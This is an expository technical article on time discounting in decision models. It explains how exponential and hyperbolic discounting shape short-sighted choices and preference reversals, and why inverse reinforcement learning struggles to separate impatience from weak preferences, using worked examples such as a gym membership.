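# Hyperbolic and short-sighted discounting, and what it does to goals inferred from behaviour

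## Discounted choice and the inference of goals from behaviour

Discounting means giving a reward less weight the later it comes. Economists, psychologists and designers of artificial agents include it in their models of how a person or a machine chooses when consequences are spread over time. It also makes it harder to work out what someone wants by watching what they do.

A person who has joined a gym but seldom goes may not care much about being fit. They may also care a good deal but steeply discount the fitness because it arrives months from now, while the effort falls today. The behaviour is the same in both cases, but an adviser who believes the first explanation would suggest cancelling the membership, while one who believes the second would look for a way to bring some of the benefit forward.

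In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier followed 7,752 members of three US health clubs over three years. Members who chose a flat monthly fee of more than $70 went 4.3 times a month on average. They paid over $17 a visit, when a ten-visit pass would have cost $10 a visit, and lost about $600 on average over the whole membership. Paying the fee is also behaviour, and it is some evidence that these members care about fitness. It isn't conclusive, since they may have misjudged how often they would go. DellaVigna and Malmendier found the pattern hard to square with standard assumptions about preferences and beliefs.

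### Sequential choice and discounted value

Researchers usually formalize the problem as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step choice. An MDP consists of a set of states the agent can be in, a set of actions, transition probabilities, and a reward function. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the current state and action. The reward function assigns each state and action a number that represents what the agent wants at that moment. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

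In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) model a gym membership as a very small MDP. In the first state, the agent can buy a membership, with reward −1, or go home, with reward 0. After buying the membership, it can exercise, with reward −16, or go home, with reward 0. If it exercises, it then enjoys the benefit, with reward 30, and the process ends. Skalse and Abate use the example to study hyperbolic discounting, in which each further step of delay reduces a reward's value by a smaller proportion, but the same numbers work just as well for exponential discounting, which is simpler.

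A discount function d(t) is the weight that an agent gives now to a reward t steps away. An exponential discounter multiplies a reward by the same constant, the discount factor γ, for each step of delay, so that d(t) = γ^t, with γ between 0 and 1. Buying, exercising and enjoying the benefit yields the stream −1, −16, 30, and its discounted sum is

−1 + γ × (−16) + γ² × 30.

This comes to −1 − 14.4 + 24.3 = 8.9 at γ = 0.9 and −1 − 8 + 7.5 = −1.5 at γ = 0.5. Going home at once is worth 0, so the first agent joins and exercises and the second goes home, although they have the same reward function.

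Two further quantities do most of the work in what follows. The value of a state, under a given policy, is the expected discounted sum of rewards from that state onward. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected discounted sum if the agent takes that action now and follows the policy afterwards:

Q(state, action) = reward now + γ × expected value of the next state.

An optimal policy takes the action with the highest Q-value in every state, and one can find it by working backwards. Once the agent with γ = 0.9 has paid for the membership, exercising has a Q-value of −16 + 0.9 × 30 = 11, and going home has a Q-value of 0. The value of having paid is therefore 11, so buying the membership has a Q-value of −1 + 0.9 × 11 = 8.9, which agrees with the sum above. For the agent with γ = 0.5, exercising has a Q-value of −16 + 0.5 × 30 = −1, so this agent goes home even if it has already paid.

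### How far ahead a discount factor reaches

A discount factor γ is easier to picture as a number of steps. The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ), so an agent who receives a reward of 1 at every step forever has the same total as an agent who does not discount and receives 1 for 1/(1−γ) steps. This number is the effective horizon, roughly how many steps ahead still matter to the agent.

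*Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) treats discounting as a fixed chance, 1−γ, that the process will end at each step. A reward t steps away then counts only if the process lasts that long, which has probability γ^t. The expected time to the end is 1/(1−γ), the same figure as before.

| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon 1/(1−γ) | Steps that hold half of the total weight | Weight on a reward 10 steps away |
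|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 3.1 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 0.90 |

Rewards beyond the effective horizon still carry about a third of the total weight for each of these discount factors, so one might prefer the measure in the third column, ln 2 / ln(1/γ). Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, calls that measure the "effective horizon" and calls 1/(1−γ) the "quasi-horizon". The two differ by less than a factor of two for the values in the table, and Hutter describes an agent with γ = 0.95 only loosely, as planning no further than about 10 to 20 steps ahead. (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use "effective horizon" in a third and more confusing sense, for the assumed horizon, which an observer adopts when inferring someone's rewards.) How far ahead a discount factor reaches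 also depends on the length of a step. A γ of 0.99 reaches a little over three months ahead if each step is a day, and more than eight years if each step is a month.

The chance that the process will end may be someone's actual reason for discounting, as well as a convenient mathematical reading of γ. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) distinguishes two meanings of γ: a preference for having rewards sooner, and the risk that outside events will end the process before the reward arrives. It adds that a constant γ may represent this risk badly when the agent's state or actions affect when the process ends. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, draw a similar line. They use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later consequence, including uncertainty and changing tastes,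 and "time preference" only for the preference for immediate over delayed utility. An impatient gym member and a patient one who expects to leave town in the spring could have the same γ, so an observer who measured it still could not tell which of the two they were watching.

### Noisy choice and its inversion

People do not always take the option with the highest Q-value. The standard way to model this is to make the probability of an action proportional to exp(α × Q-value), where α is the precision of choice. This formula is called softmax or Boltzmann rationality. At α = 0 the agent picks at random, and as α grows it settles on the best action. For the member with γ = 0.9 who has paid, exercising is worth 11 and going home 0. This member exercises 75% of the time at α = 0.1 and almost always at α = 1. The member with γ = 0.5, for whom exercising is worth −1, still exercises 27% of the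 time at α = 1.

The randomness may consist of mistakes, or the agent may always choose what is best at that moment for reasons the observer cannot see, such as a cold or a bad night's sleep. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that this second account leads to the same softmax formula if the hidden reasons follow a bell-like distribution called the extreme value distribution. The two accounts use different Q-values in the formula. In the hidden-reasons account, the agent plans knowing that more such reasons will turn up later, whereas in the common form of the mistakes account, it plans as if it would choose perfectly from then on.

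Any rule of this kind, which takes a reward function and returns a policy, is a behavioural model. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) runs a behavioural model backwards: given the policy, or a record of choices, it looks for a reward function that would have produced it. The gym shows how this goes. Suppose an observer sees that a member who has paid exercises on 27% of occasions and goes home on 73%. Under the softmax formula, the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities equals α times the difference between the two Q-values. That logarithm is about −1. If the observer takes α to be 1, exercising must be worth 1 less than going home. If the observer also knows that the effort costs 16, then

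−16 + γ × benefit = −1, and so γ × benefit = 15.

To estimate the benefit, the observer has to assume a discount factor. The benefit is 16.7 if γ = 0.9, 20 if γ = 0.75, and 30 if γ = 0.5. All three pairs of discount factor and benefit yield the same behaviour at the gym door, so watching the same choice a thousand more times would not help to choose between them. More generally, behaviour alone usually cannot separate a weak desire for a distant reward from a steep discount on it.

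Realistic problems have too many states for this arithmetic, so algorithms typically propose a reward function, compute the policy it implies, compare that policy with the observed choices, and adjust the function. In Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, the observer starts with a probability distribution over reward functions and uses the softmax formula to update it on each observed action. Rawat and Rust describe an application of IRL to Google Maps that fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24%.

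How much an error in the inferred reward matters depends on which of two uses of IRL, distinguished by Skalse and Abate, the observer has in mind. If the aim is imitation, a machine that behaves as the person did, any of the three pairs above would do, since each reproduces the 27%. The other use is to learn what the person wants in order to act on it. Suppose a clinic offers the same fitness benefit immediately, for an effort with a disutility of 25. A member who values the benefit at 30 should accept, but an adviser who had inferred a value of 20 would decline on the member's behalf, even though that inference fit every past choice perfectly.

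A perfect fit is easy to get. Rawat and Rust point out that one can always set the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability with which the person chose it. With α at 1, this reward reproduces the observed behaviour exactly, whatever the person was after. It fails when the environment changes, and imitation then suffers too. Rawat and Rust give the example of a self-driving car whose reward function was inferred from city driving. If the inference has confused what drivers want with how city traffic moves, the car may drive well in the city but fail in the country. A wrong reward is therefore harmless only for imitation under conditions close to those of the original data.

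Econometricians have worked on the same problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. IRL came more than a decade later, with a paper by Ng and Russell in 2000, and according to Rawat and Rust the two fields arrived at much the same mathematics independently. IRL researchers mostly want machines to perform tasks for which nobody can write down a reward function, while econometricians want to predict how people would respond to an untried policy. Denmark, for instance, has long taxed new cars very heavily, so there is little record of how Danes behave when the tax is low. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated car buyers' preferences under the existing tax and then computed what the same buyers would do under different taxes. They concluded that a lower tax on cars with a higher one on fuel would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions. Such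 predictions depend on getting the preferences right, and in most of this work researchers treat the discount factor as known.

### Samuelson's model and his doubts about it

Paul Samuelson introduced exponential discounting to economics as a general model in a short article in 1937. Earlier writers had explained saving and spending by a mixture of motives. In 1834, John Rae named the wish to leave something to one's heirs, the capacity for self-restraint, the uncertainty of life and the excitement of a pleasure close at hand. Samuelson's discounted utility model combined these motives into one number, the discount rate. In the model, a person maximises the sum of the utilities of all future moments, each weighted by γ^t.

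The article's title was "A Note on Measurement of Utility", and Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, argues that the title is accurate: Samuelson wanted a way to measure utility, and the theory of choice over time came out along the way. His procedure looks remarkably like IRL. A person receives a sum of money and spreads their spending over a fixed period, while the unspent part earns interest at rate r. If the person maximises discounted utility, then at each time t

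γ^t × U′(x) = λ × e^(−rt),

where x is the rate of spending at that time, U′(x) is the utility of spending slightly more, and λ is a constant. The observer sees the spending and knows the interest rate, and so can read off U′ at each level of spending and reconstruct the utility function. But this works only for an observer who already has γ. Samuelson assumed as much, and suggested that an experimenter could find it by varying the interest rate until the person's spending stayed level over time. Fievet contrasts this with a result of Fishburn and Rubinstein from 1982, by which many different pairs of discount rate and utility function represent the same preferences over dated rewards.

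Samuelson did not think that the model described people. He listed its "serious limitations" and wrote that it was "completely arbitrary" to assume that anyone maximises a sum of this form. He also denied any connection between utility in his sense and welfare, a warning that applies to anyone who hopes to infer from people's choices what would be good for them. Economists still adopted the model almost at once, both to describe behaviour and as a standard for public policy. Frederick and colleagues attributed its success largely to its simplicity and its resemblance to the familiar compound interest formula, since nobody had yet shown that it described people accurately.

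## How a lower discount factor produces short-sighted choices

Suppose an agent must choose between a reward of 2 that arrives after one step and a reward of 10 that arrives after ten steps. The smaller reward is worth 2γ to the agent now and the larger one 10γ^10, so the agent waits only if

10γ^10 > 2γ, or equivalently γ^9 > 0.2.

An agent waits for the 10 if its γ is above about 0.836, the ninth root of 0.2, and takes the 2 if its γ is lower.

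| Discount factor γ | Value now of 2 after one step | Value now of 10 after ten steps | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.60 | 1.07 | Takes the 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.80 | 3.49 | Waits for the 10 |

Both values change smoothly with γ, but the choice switches abruptly, so agents with γ = 0.83 and γ = 0.84 make opposite choices here even though they weigh the future almost identically. Noise makes the switch more gradual. Under the softmax formula with α = 1, the agent waits 37% of the time at γ = 0.8 and 84% at γ = 0.9.

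An agent waits for a larger reward R that comes g steps after a small reward r only if its discount factor γ is above (r/R)^(1/g). Delay therefore matters much more than size. For rewards of 2 and 10 that are nine steps apart, the threshold is 0.84. Raising the larger reward to 100 lowers the threshold only to 0.65. Keeping it at 10 but extending the gap to ninety steps raises the threshold to 0.98, and an agent with γ = 0.9 would then wait only for a reward above about 26,000.

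### Discount factors of zero and close to one

At γ = 0 every later reward has a weight of zero, so the agent chooses the action with the largest immediate reward, regardless of where it leads. (In the example neither reward is immediate, so this agent is indifferent.) In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) hold the reward function fixed and consider every possible set of transition probabilities. At γ = 0 only one policy can be optimal, unless two actions tie for the best immediate reward. The set of policies that could be optimal never shrinks as γ rises. With ten states and two actions, it grows from 1 to at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies, provided that some states offer a better reward than others.

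The optimal policy stops changing once γ is close enough to 1. David Blackwell proved this in 1962 for problems with finitely many states and actions, and a policy that stays optimal from some γ all the way up to 1 is called Blackwell-optimal. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) set out the proof in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*. The value of a fixed policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the values of two policies either coincide everywhere or cross only finitely many times. A finite problem has finitely many policies to compare (those that choose at random can be left out), so there is a last crossing below 1, after which the ranking of policies no longer changes. In the example, that crossing is at 0.836. By the same reasoning, as *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) notes, the range of γ from 0 to 1 splits into finitely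 many segments, each with its own optimal policy.

Grand-Clément and Petrik show that a choice can flip more than once as the discount factor γ rises. In their example, one action pays 1 immediately. Another pays nothing at first, then 6, then −8, so it is worth 6γ − 8γ², which is more than 1 only for γ between 0.25 and 0.5. A very impatient agent takes the 1 because the 6 is too distant, and a patient agent takes it because of the loss that follows the 6. An observer who sees someone take the 1 therefore cannot tell whether that person is patient or impatient. Grand-Clément and Petrik also show that one can build a problem in which the better of two policies alternates any number of times as γ rises.

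How close γ must be to 1 to produce the best long-run behaviour depends heavily on the problem. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, report that with n states and random transitions, the effective horizon at the threshold can be of the order of 2^(n/3), which is about a million steps for 60 states. But Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *Optimal discounting for offline Input-Driven MDP*, point out that some problems involve no real trade-off over time, so a low γ is enough for the best long-run behaviour.

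*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies Blackwell's result to language models that reason in steps. Any finite collection of reasoning problems has a single threshold below 1, and any discount factor γ between that threshold and 1 still selects a policy that is optimal without discounting. Of two solutions that earn the same reward, discounting then favours the one that earns it sooner.

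### Why investment, exploration and detours go first

As γ falls, an agent tends to first stop choosing options that carry an immediate penalty and a later reward. The penalty keeps its full weight, while the reward loses weight with every step of delay. Accepting a penalty of 1 for a reward of 2 is worthwhile at any γ above 0.5 if the reward comes on the next step. If it comes after five steps, γ must exceed 0.87, and after twenty steps, 0.97. A distant reward with no penalty also loses value, but its value never falls below zero, so an agent with nothing better to do will still pursue it. An option with an early penalty has negative value once γ is low enough, and then the agent prefers to do nothing.

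In the gym example, buying a membership and exercising is worthwhile only if γ is above 0.59. For someone who already has a membership, 0.53 is enough, because they have already paid the fee and the benefit is one step nearer. Someone with γ = 0.55 would use a membership they received as a present but would not buy one.

Exploration gives up some reward now for information that may increase reward later. Suppose a diner's usual restaurant is worth 5 on every visit. A new restaurant is worth 10 with probability 1/4 and otherwise 0, and one visit is enough to find out. That visit is worth 2.5 less on average than a visit to the usual restaurant. But there is a 1/4 chance of gaining an extra 5 on every later visit, which is worth 1.25 × γ/(1−γ) on average. The diner should try the new restaurant only if γ is above 2/3.

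Valuing information for its own sake doesn't make an agent explore more when it discounts the future steeply. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares an agent that plans only for reward with one that also values reducing its uncertainty. In a simulated diagnosis task and a task of choosing among options with unknown payoffs, the two behaved identically at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.99, the success rate of the agent that valued information was 7 percentage points higher in the diagnosis task and 22 points higher in the other.

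Steep discounting can keep an agent from ever reaching its goal. Suppose a robot can circle where it is, with a penalty of 1 per step, or cross rough ground once, with a penalty of 12, and reach its goal with no further penalty. At γ = 0.9, circling forever has a discounted penalty of 1/(1−0.9) = 10, so the robot never crosses, even though the undiscounted total grows without limit. It would cross if γ were above 0.917. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) warns of this danger and considers discounting a poor heuristic for robots. It mentions minimising the average penalty per step as one alternative. A well-chosen γ would also prevent the problem, but choosing it requires knowing in advance roughly how large the penalty for crossing is.

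### Impatience without changes of plan

An exponential discounter with a low γ is impatient but consistent. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.8 can choose between a reward of 2 after 21 steps and a reward of 10 after 30 steps. The larger reward is worth 0.67 times as much to it as the smaller one. Twenty steps later, the delays are one step and ten steps, as in the original example. Both values have grown by the same factor, 1/0.8^20, so the ratio is still 0.67. The agent prefers the 2 throughout, just as an agent with γ = 0.9 always prefers the 10.

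Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that, among discount functions that depend only on the delay, only exponential discounting ensures that a ranking of options never changes as time passes. To keep rankings fixed, the weight on step t+1 relative to step t must be the same for every t, so the ratio d(t+1)/d(t) is a constant, γ. Under hyperbolic discounting the ratio rises with t, which makes preference reversals possible.

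*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) extends Strotz's result to agents whose discount function changes as they age. Such an agent is time-consistent exactly when its weights on future dates stay proportional to the weights it gave those dates at the start. A worker who cares only about what happens before a fixed retirement date meets this condition, even though their horizon shrinks every year.

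In the gym example, an exponential discounter buys a membership only if γ is above 0.59, and anyone with such a γ still wants to exercise after paying. Someone who joins and then stays away must have chosen noisily, been mistaken about the gym, or discounted non-exponentially.

### Planning cut-offs and unforeseen consequences

An agent may take the 2 without discounting steeply, because it plans a fixed number of steps ahead and ignores everything beyond. Skalse and Abate express this as a discount function that equals 1 up to step n and 0 afterwards. With n = 5, the agent counts the 2 and ignores the 10. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) uses the term "effective planning window" for the shortest look-ahead at which such a planner still acts optimally, which is ten steps in this example. An agent that does not discount may also take the 2 because it fails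 to foresee what waiting would bring. It does so if it puts the chance of getting the 10 below 20%.

The same act can therefore come from steep discounting, a planning cut-off or a mistaken belief. In the table, the agent that plans five steps ahead and the agent that does not know about the reward of 10 do not discount. The agents begin to behave differently when the choice is changed.

| Change to the choice | Discounts at γ = 0.8 | Plans five steps ahead | Does not know of the 10 |
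|---|---|---|---|
| None | Takes the 2 | Takes the 2 | Takes the 2 |
| The 10 becomes a 20 | Waits | Takes the 2 | Takes the 2 |
| Both rewards come ten steps later | Takes the 2 | Is indifferent | Takes the 2 |
| Someone tells the agent about the 10 | Takes the 2 | Depends on the reason for the cut-off | Waits |

The most direct way to test whether an agent has a cut-off is to increase the later reward. The agent with γ = 0.8 waits once that reward exceeds 14.9, but an agent that does not look that far ahead will not wait, however large the reward is.

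Giving an agent information is a good way to test for mistaken beliefs, but it distinguishes them less reliably from cut-offs. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, model a short planning horizon as a result of limited computation. An agent that stops at five steps because it cannot calculate further might well wait if someone did the calculation for it, whereas an agent that does not care about anything beyond five steps would not.

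Shah and colleagues also simulate these biases on a grid of squares with rewards and penalties, where the agent sometimes slips sideways when it moves. The agent with a short horizon goes straight to a nearby small reward and never discovers that a larger one exists. An overconfident agent, which underestimates the chance of slipping, aims for a distant reward but takes the shortest path, past a region of heavy penalties. An underconfident agent makes a long detour around penalties that it would probably never have met. Mistaken beliefs about slipping can therefore make an agent too cautious or not cautious enough, whereas a short horizon only keeps it from considering what is far away.

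Suppose, for example, that a graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who saw only the student's behaviour might infer that the student cares little about deadlines. The two-week forecast suggests a mistaken belief instead, so it helps to record what people expect as well as what they do.

A cut-off that moves forward with the agent also makes its plans inconsistent over time. Suppose an agent that plans five steps ahead can have a reward of 2 after four steps or 10 after six. It plans to take the 2. One step later, the 10 is five steps away, so the agent plans to take that instead. It becomes more patient as the rewards approach, whereas a hyperbolic discounter typically becomes less patient.

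Lattimore and Hutter describe a case in which a short-sighted agent never collects a reward. The reward is worth 1/2 if the agent collects it immediately, 2/3 if it waits one step, 3/4 if it waits two, and so on. An agent that counts only the present step and the next always plans to collect on the next step, because the reward will be slightly larger then. When that step comes, it makes the same calculation again, so it never collects anything. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 waits two steps and collects 3/4. Lattimore and Hutter add that game-playing programs routinely search to a fixed depth and seldom have serious problems of this kind, presumably because few games have such a reward structure.

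### The loss from planning with too low a discount factor

A designer may give a machine a low γ to save computation, and an adviser may underestimate how patient a client is. In both cases someone chooses a policy that is optimal for γ when the true discount factor is a higher number, γ₀. If all rewards lie between 0 and Rmax, the resulting loss in value, measured with γ₀, is at most

(γ₀ − γ) × Rmax / ((1−γ₀)(1−γ)).

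Since no reward is negative, the short-sighted policy is worth at least as much under γ₀ as under γ. It is optimal under γ, so it is worth at least as much there as the far-sighted policy. The loss therefore cannot exceed the drop in the far-sighted policy's value when γ replaces γ₀. That drop is largest if the policy earns Rmax at every step, when it equals Rmax × (1/(1−γ₀) − 1/(1−γ)), which is the expression above. The bound is the difference between the two effective horizons, multiplied by the largest reward.

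For γ₀ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the effective horizons are 100 and 10, so the bound is 90 × Rmax. A policy can be worth at most 100 × Rmax, so the bound allows a loss of up to 90% of the maximum possible value.

The loss can come close to the bound. Suppose an agent can receive either 1 at each of the next seven steps and nothing afterwards, or nothing for seven steps and then 1 at every step forever. At γ = 0.9, the seven immediate rewards are worth 5.2 and the endless later ones 4.8, so the agent takes the immediate ones. At γ₀ = 0.99, the immediate rewards are worth 6.8 and the later ones 93.2, so the agent's choice loses 86.4, against a bound of 90.

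In most problems, however, the bound is far larger than the actual loss. In the choice between 2 and 10, an agent with γ = 0.9 waits, as an agent with γ₀ = 0.99 would, so it loses nothing, while the bound is 900. Even at γ = 0.8, where the agent wrongly takes the 2, the loss is 7.1 and the bound is 950. Petrik and Scherrer, in *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*, prove that the same expression bounds the gap between the best achievable value under γ₀ and the best under γ, and that this gap can reach the bound. But this gap can be large even when the agent loses nothing. If an agent has only one available action, which always gives a reward of Rmax, the two values differ by 90 × Rmax for γ = 0.9 and γ₀ = 0.99, but the loss is zero because the agent has no other action to take.

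A tighter bound has to take account of what the agent's actions can change. Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, derive bounds of this kind. One of them uses two quantities. The first, δ, measures how much the choice of action can alter the probabilities of the next state, from 0 (not at all) to 2 (completely). The other, κ, is the largest difference in value between any two states for an agent that plans with γ. The loss is then at most

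(δ/2) × κ × (γ₀ − γ) / ((1−γ₀)(1 − γ₀(1−δ/2))).

With δ = 0.2 and κ = 2 × Rmax, the bound is 16.5 × Rmax for the same two discount factors. With δ = 0 it is zero, because actions have no influence on later states and an agent with γ = 0 does as well as any other. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2024) tightens the bound by counting only the states in which the short-sighted and far-sighted policies differ. It gives the example of recommender systems, where the designer can safely ignore the future if today's recommendation does not affect how people respond to tomorrow's. All these figures are for an agent that plans with an accurate model of its environment. When the agent has to estimate the model from limited data, a lower γ can improve its choices.

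## Hyperbolic discounting and plans that are later abandoned

Hyperbolic discounting gives a reward t steps away the weight

d(t) = 1/(1 + kt),

where a larger k means steeper discounting. A reward loses half its value over the first 1/k steps. With k = 1, an agent values a reward of 2 after one step at 2/2 = 1.00 and a reward of 10 after ten steps at 10/11 = 0.91, so it takes the 2. If both rewards come one step later, they are worth 2/3 = 0.67 and 10/12 = 0.83, and the agent prefers the 10. An agent that looks at the pair when the 2 is still two steps away therefore plans to wait for the 10. One step later it takes the 2, although it has learned nothing new.

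A hyperbolic discounter prefers a reward R that comes g steps after a smaller reward r when the smaller one is more than rg/(R−r) − 1/k steps away. For the 2 and the 10, this threshold is 2.25 − 1/k, or 1.25 steps at k = 1. If k is below 0.44, the agent waits for the 10 even when it could have the 2 immediately. However large k is, the agent prefers the 10 whenever the 2 is more than 2.25 steps away. An agent with steep hyperbolic discounting can therefore make far-sighted plans, but it abandons them once the smaller reward is close.

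Economists more often use quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which Phelps and Pollak introduced in 1968 and Laibson made popular in 1997. It gives rewards at successive time steps, starting now, the weights 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on, with β below 1. Cheung (2024) describes it as discounting at a constant rate, with a premium on an immediate reward. The table shows the share of its value that a reward keeps when it is delayed by one more step.

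| Move | Exponential, γ = 0.9 | Hyperbolic, k = 1 | Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.5, δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From now to one step away | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| From one step to two | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| From ten steps to eleven | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

*It will be worth it, in the end* illustrates how both non-exponential functions can produce a reversal from the same pair of rewards. The reversals happen at different times. The quasi-hyperbolic agent in the table prefers 2 now to 10 after nine steps (2.00 to 1.94). If both rewards come one step later, it prefers the 10 (1.74 to 0.90), and it still does at any greater distance, because β then reduces both values by the same factor. It switches to the 2 only when the 2 is available immediately, whereas the hyperbolic agent with k = 1 already prefers the 2 one step earlier.

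Hyperbolic discounting also has no effective horizon. Its weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on add up to infinity, so a reward of 1 at every step forever would have infinite value. Skalse and Abate mostly avoid the problem by considering only processes that must end within a fixed number of steps.

### Why only exponential discounting avoids reversals

To see why Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, singled out exponential discounting, consider a pair of rewards between which the agent is indifferent. A reward of d(s) now and a reward of 1 after s steps are both worth d(s). If both move t steps further away, they are worth d(t) × d(s) and d(t+s). An agent whose rankings never change must still be indifferent, so

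d(t+s) = d(t) × d(s) for every t and s.

With s = 1 this becomes d(t+1) = d(t) × d(1). Each step of delay multiplies the weight by the same number, d(1), which is the discount factor γ.

Wherever this equation fails, some pair of rewards produces a reversal. For the hyperbola with k = 1, d(1) × d(1) is 1/4 but d(2) is 1/3. Suppose the agent can choose between a reward of 0.6 and a reward of 1 that comes one step later. One step before the smaller reward is available, the agent prefers to wait for the larger one, because their discounted values are 0.30 and 0.33. Once the smaller reward is available, the agent takes it, because the values are now 0.60 and 0.50. The same reversal occurs if the smaller reward is anything between 0.50 and 0.67.

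*Robo-Dopamine* (2025) uses the same equation to choose a discount factor γ for robots. In continuous time, the equation's only continuous solution is e^(−λt), where λ is constant. A designer who changes the length h of a robot's time step can therefore set γ to e^(−λh) without changing the robot's preferences.

The argument assumes that the agent measures delay from the present and so restarts its discount function at every step. An agent that instead attaches fixed weights to dates, like the worker with a fixed retirement date, never reverses a preference. If it permanently gives date t the weight 1/(1+t), it begins as an ordinary hyperbolic discounter, but by date 20 one more step of delay reduces a reward's value by less than 5%, whereas restarting the hyperbola would reduce it by half. A hyperbolic discounter abandons its plans, therefore, because of the restarting together with the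 shape of the curve. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) extends its results on exponential discounters to agents with weights attached to dates, provided that the weights fall faster than exponentially.

An agent whose discounting is only slightly inconsistent over time loses little by changing its plans. Lattimore and Hutter prove that the loss, judged by the agent's original discount weights, is at most roughly the sum of the changes in those weights. Rounding errors in an exponential discount function, for example, cannot cause a large loss.

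### Resolute, naive and sophisticated agents

When an agent's preferences change over time, it is not obvious which policy is best for it. Skalse and Abate distinguish three types of agent. A resolute agent maximises value as calculated at the start and ignores any later change in its preferences. At each step, a naive agent works out the best plan from where it now stands and takes the first action of that plan, without considering that it may later abandon it. A sophisticated agent correctly predicts what it will do later and chooses the best action given that prediction. All three behave the same way under exponential discounting.

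They come apart in the gym example, with its rewards of −1 for buying, −16 for exercising and 30 for the benefit. Skalse and Abate use d(t) = 1/(1+t), so buying, exercising and enjoying the benefit is worth

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

at the start. This is better than going home, which is worth 0. After the agent has paid, exercising and enjoying the benefit is worth

−16 + 30/2 = −1,

so going home is now better.

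| Agent | At the start | After paying | Value by its preferences at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Buys a membership | Exercises | 1 |
| Naive | Buys a membership | Goes home | −1 |
| Sophisticated | Goes home | Would go home | 0 |

The naive agent pays for a membership it never uses. The sophisticated agent foresees this and saves the fee, but it also misses the benefit it wanted at the start.

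Under hyperbolic discounting, buying the membership takes less patience than using it, the reverse of the exponential case. A naive agent buys at any k below 1.59 but exercises only if k is below 0.875, because it discounts both the effort and the benefit when it buys but gives the effort full weight when it is time to exercise.

A sophisticated agent can sometimes get what it wanted at the start by restricting its later choices. Suppose the gym offers a contract with a penalty of 2 for paying and then staying away. After paying, exercising is worth −1 and going home −2, so the agent will exercise. It can predict this, so it signs the contract and then behaves like the resolute agent. A naive agent sees no need for the contract, since it already expects to exercise.

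Lattimore and Hutter treat a sophisticated agent's successive selves as players in a game, each controlling one step and having its own preferences. They look for a policy that no player would want to depart from when its turn comes. The course notes *Naive QH Discounting* (2024) present a more general idea from O'Donoghue and Rabin, the "perception-perfect strategy", in which a person always chooses what is best given their present preferences and their beliefs about their later behaviour. These beliefs are correct for a sophisticated person and wrong for a naive one.

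### Which policies exist and why they may not be unique

Skalse and Abate prove that a deterministic policy of each of the three types exists for any discount function, in any process that must end within a fixed number of steps. A naive or sophisticated agent's policy need only depend on its current state, because the agent has the same preferences every time it reaches that state.

A resolute agent may have to keep track of time. Suppose it reaches a state where it can take a reward of 2 immediately or wait one step for a reward of 3. If it starts in that state, the 2 is worth 2 and the 3 is worth 1.5, so it takes the 2. If it started two steps earlier, the 2 was worth 0.67 at the start and the 3 was worth 0.75, so it must wait for the 3.

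A sophisticated agent may have several policies available, and they can differ in value. In Skalse and Abate's example, the agent first chooses between receiving 1/2 at once and moving on. If it moves on, it chooses between 1 immediately and 2 one step later. At k = 1 it is then indifferent, since 2/2 = 1. At the start, however, taking the 1 is worth 1/2 and waiting for the 2 is worth 2/3. An agent that will wait for the 2 should therefore move on, while an agent that would take the 1 loses nothing by taking the 1/2 at once. Both policies are sophisticated, because every action is the best available given what comes later, but the first is worth 2/3 at the start and the second is worth 1/2.

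An exponential discounter cannot be in this position, because two options that tie later must also have tied earlier. Averaging the two policies doesn't help either. An agent that chooses at random in both places values moving on at 7/12, so it should never take the 1/2, but it does so half the time. Skalse and Abate specify that the agent picks at random among actions that tie when it reaches them, then work backwards to get a unique policy.

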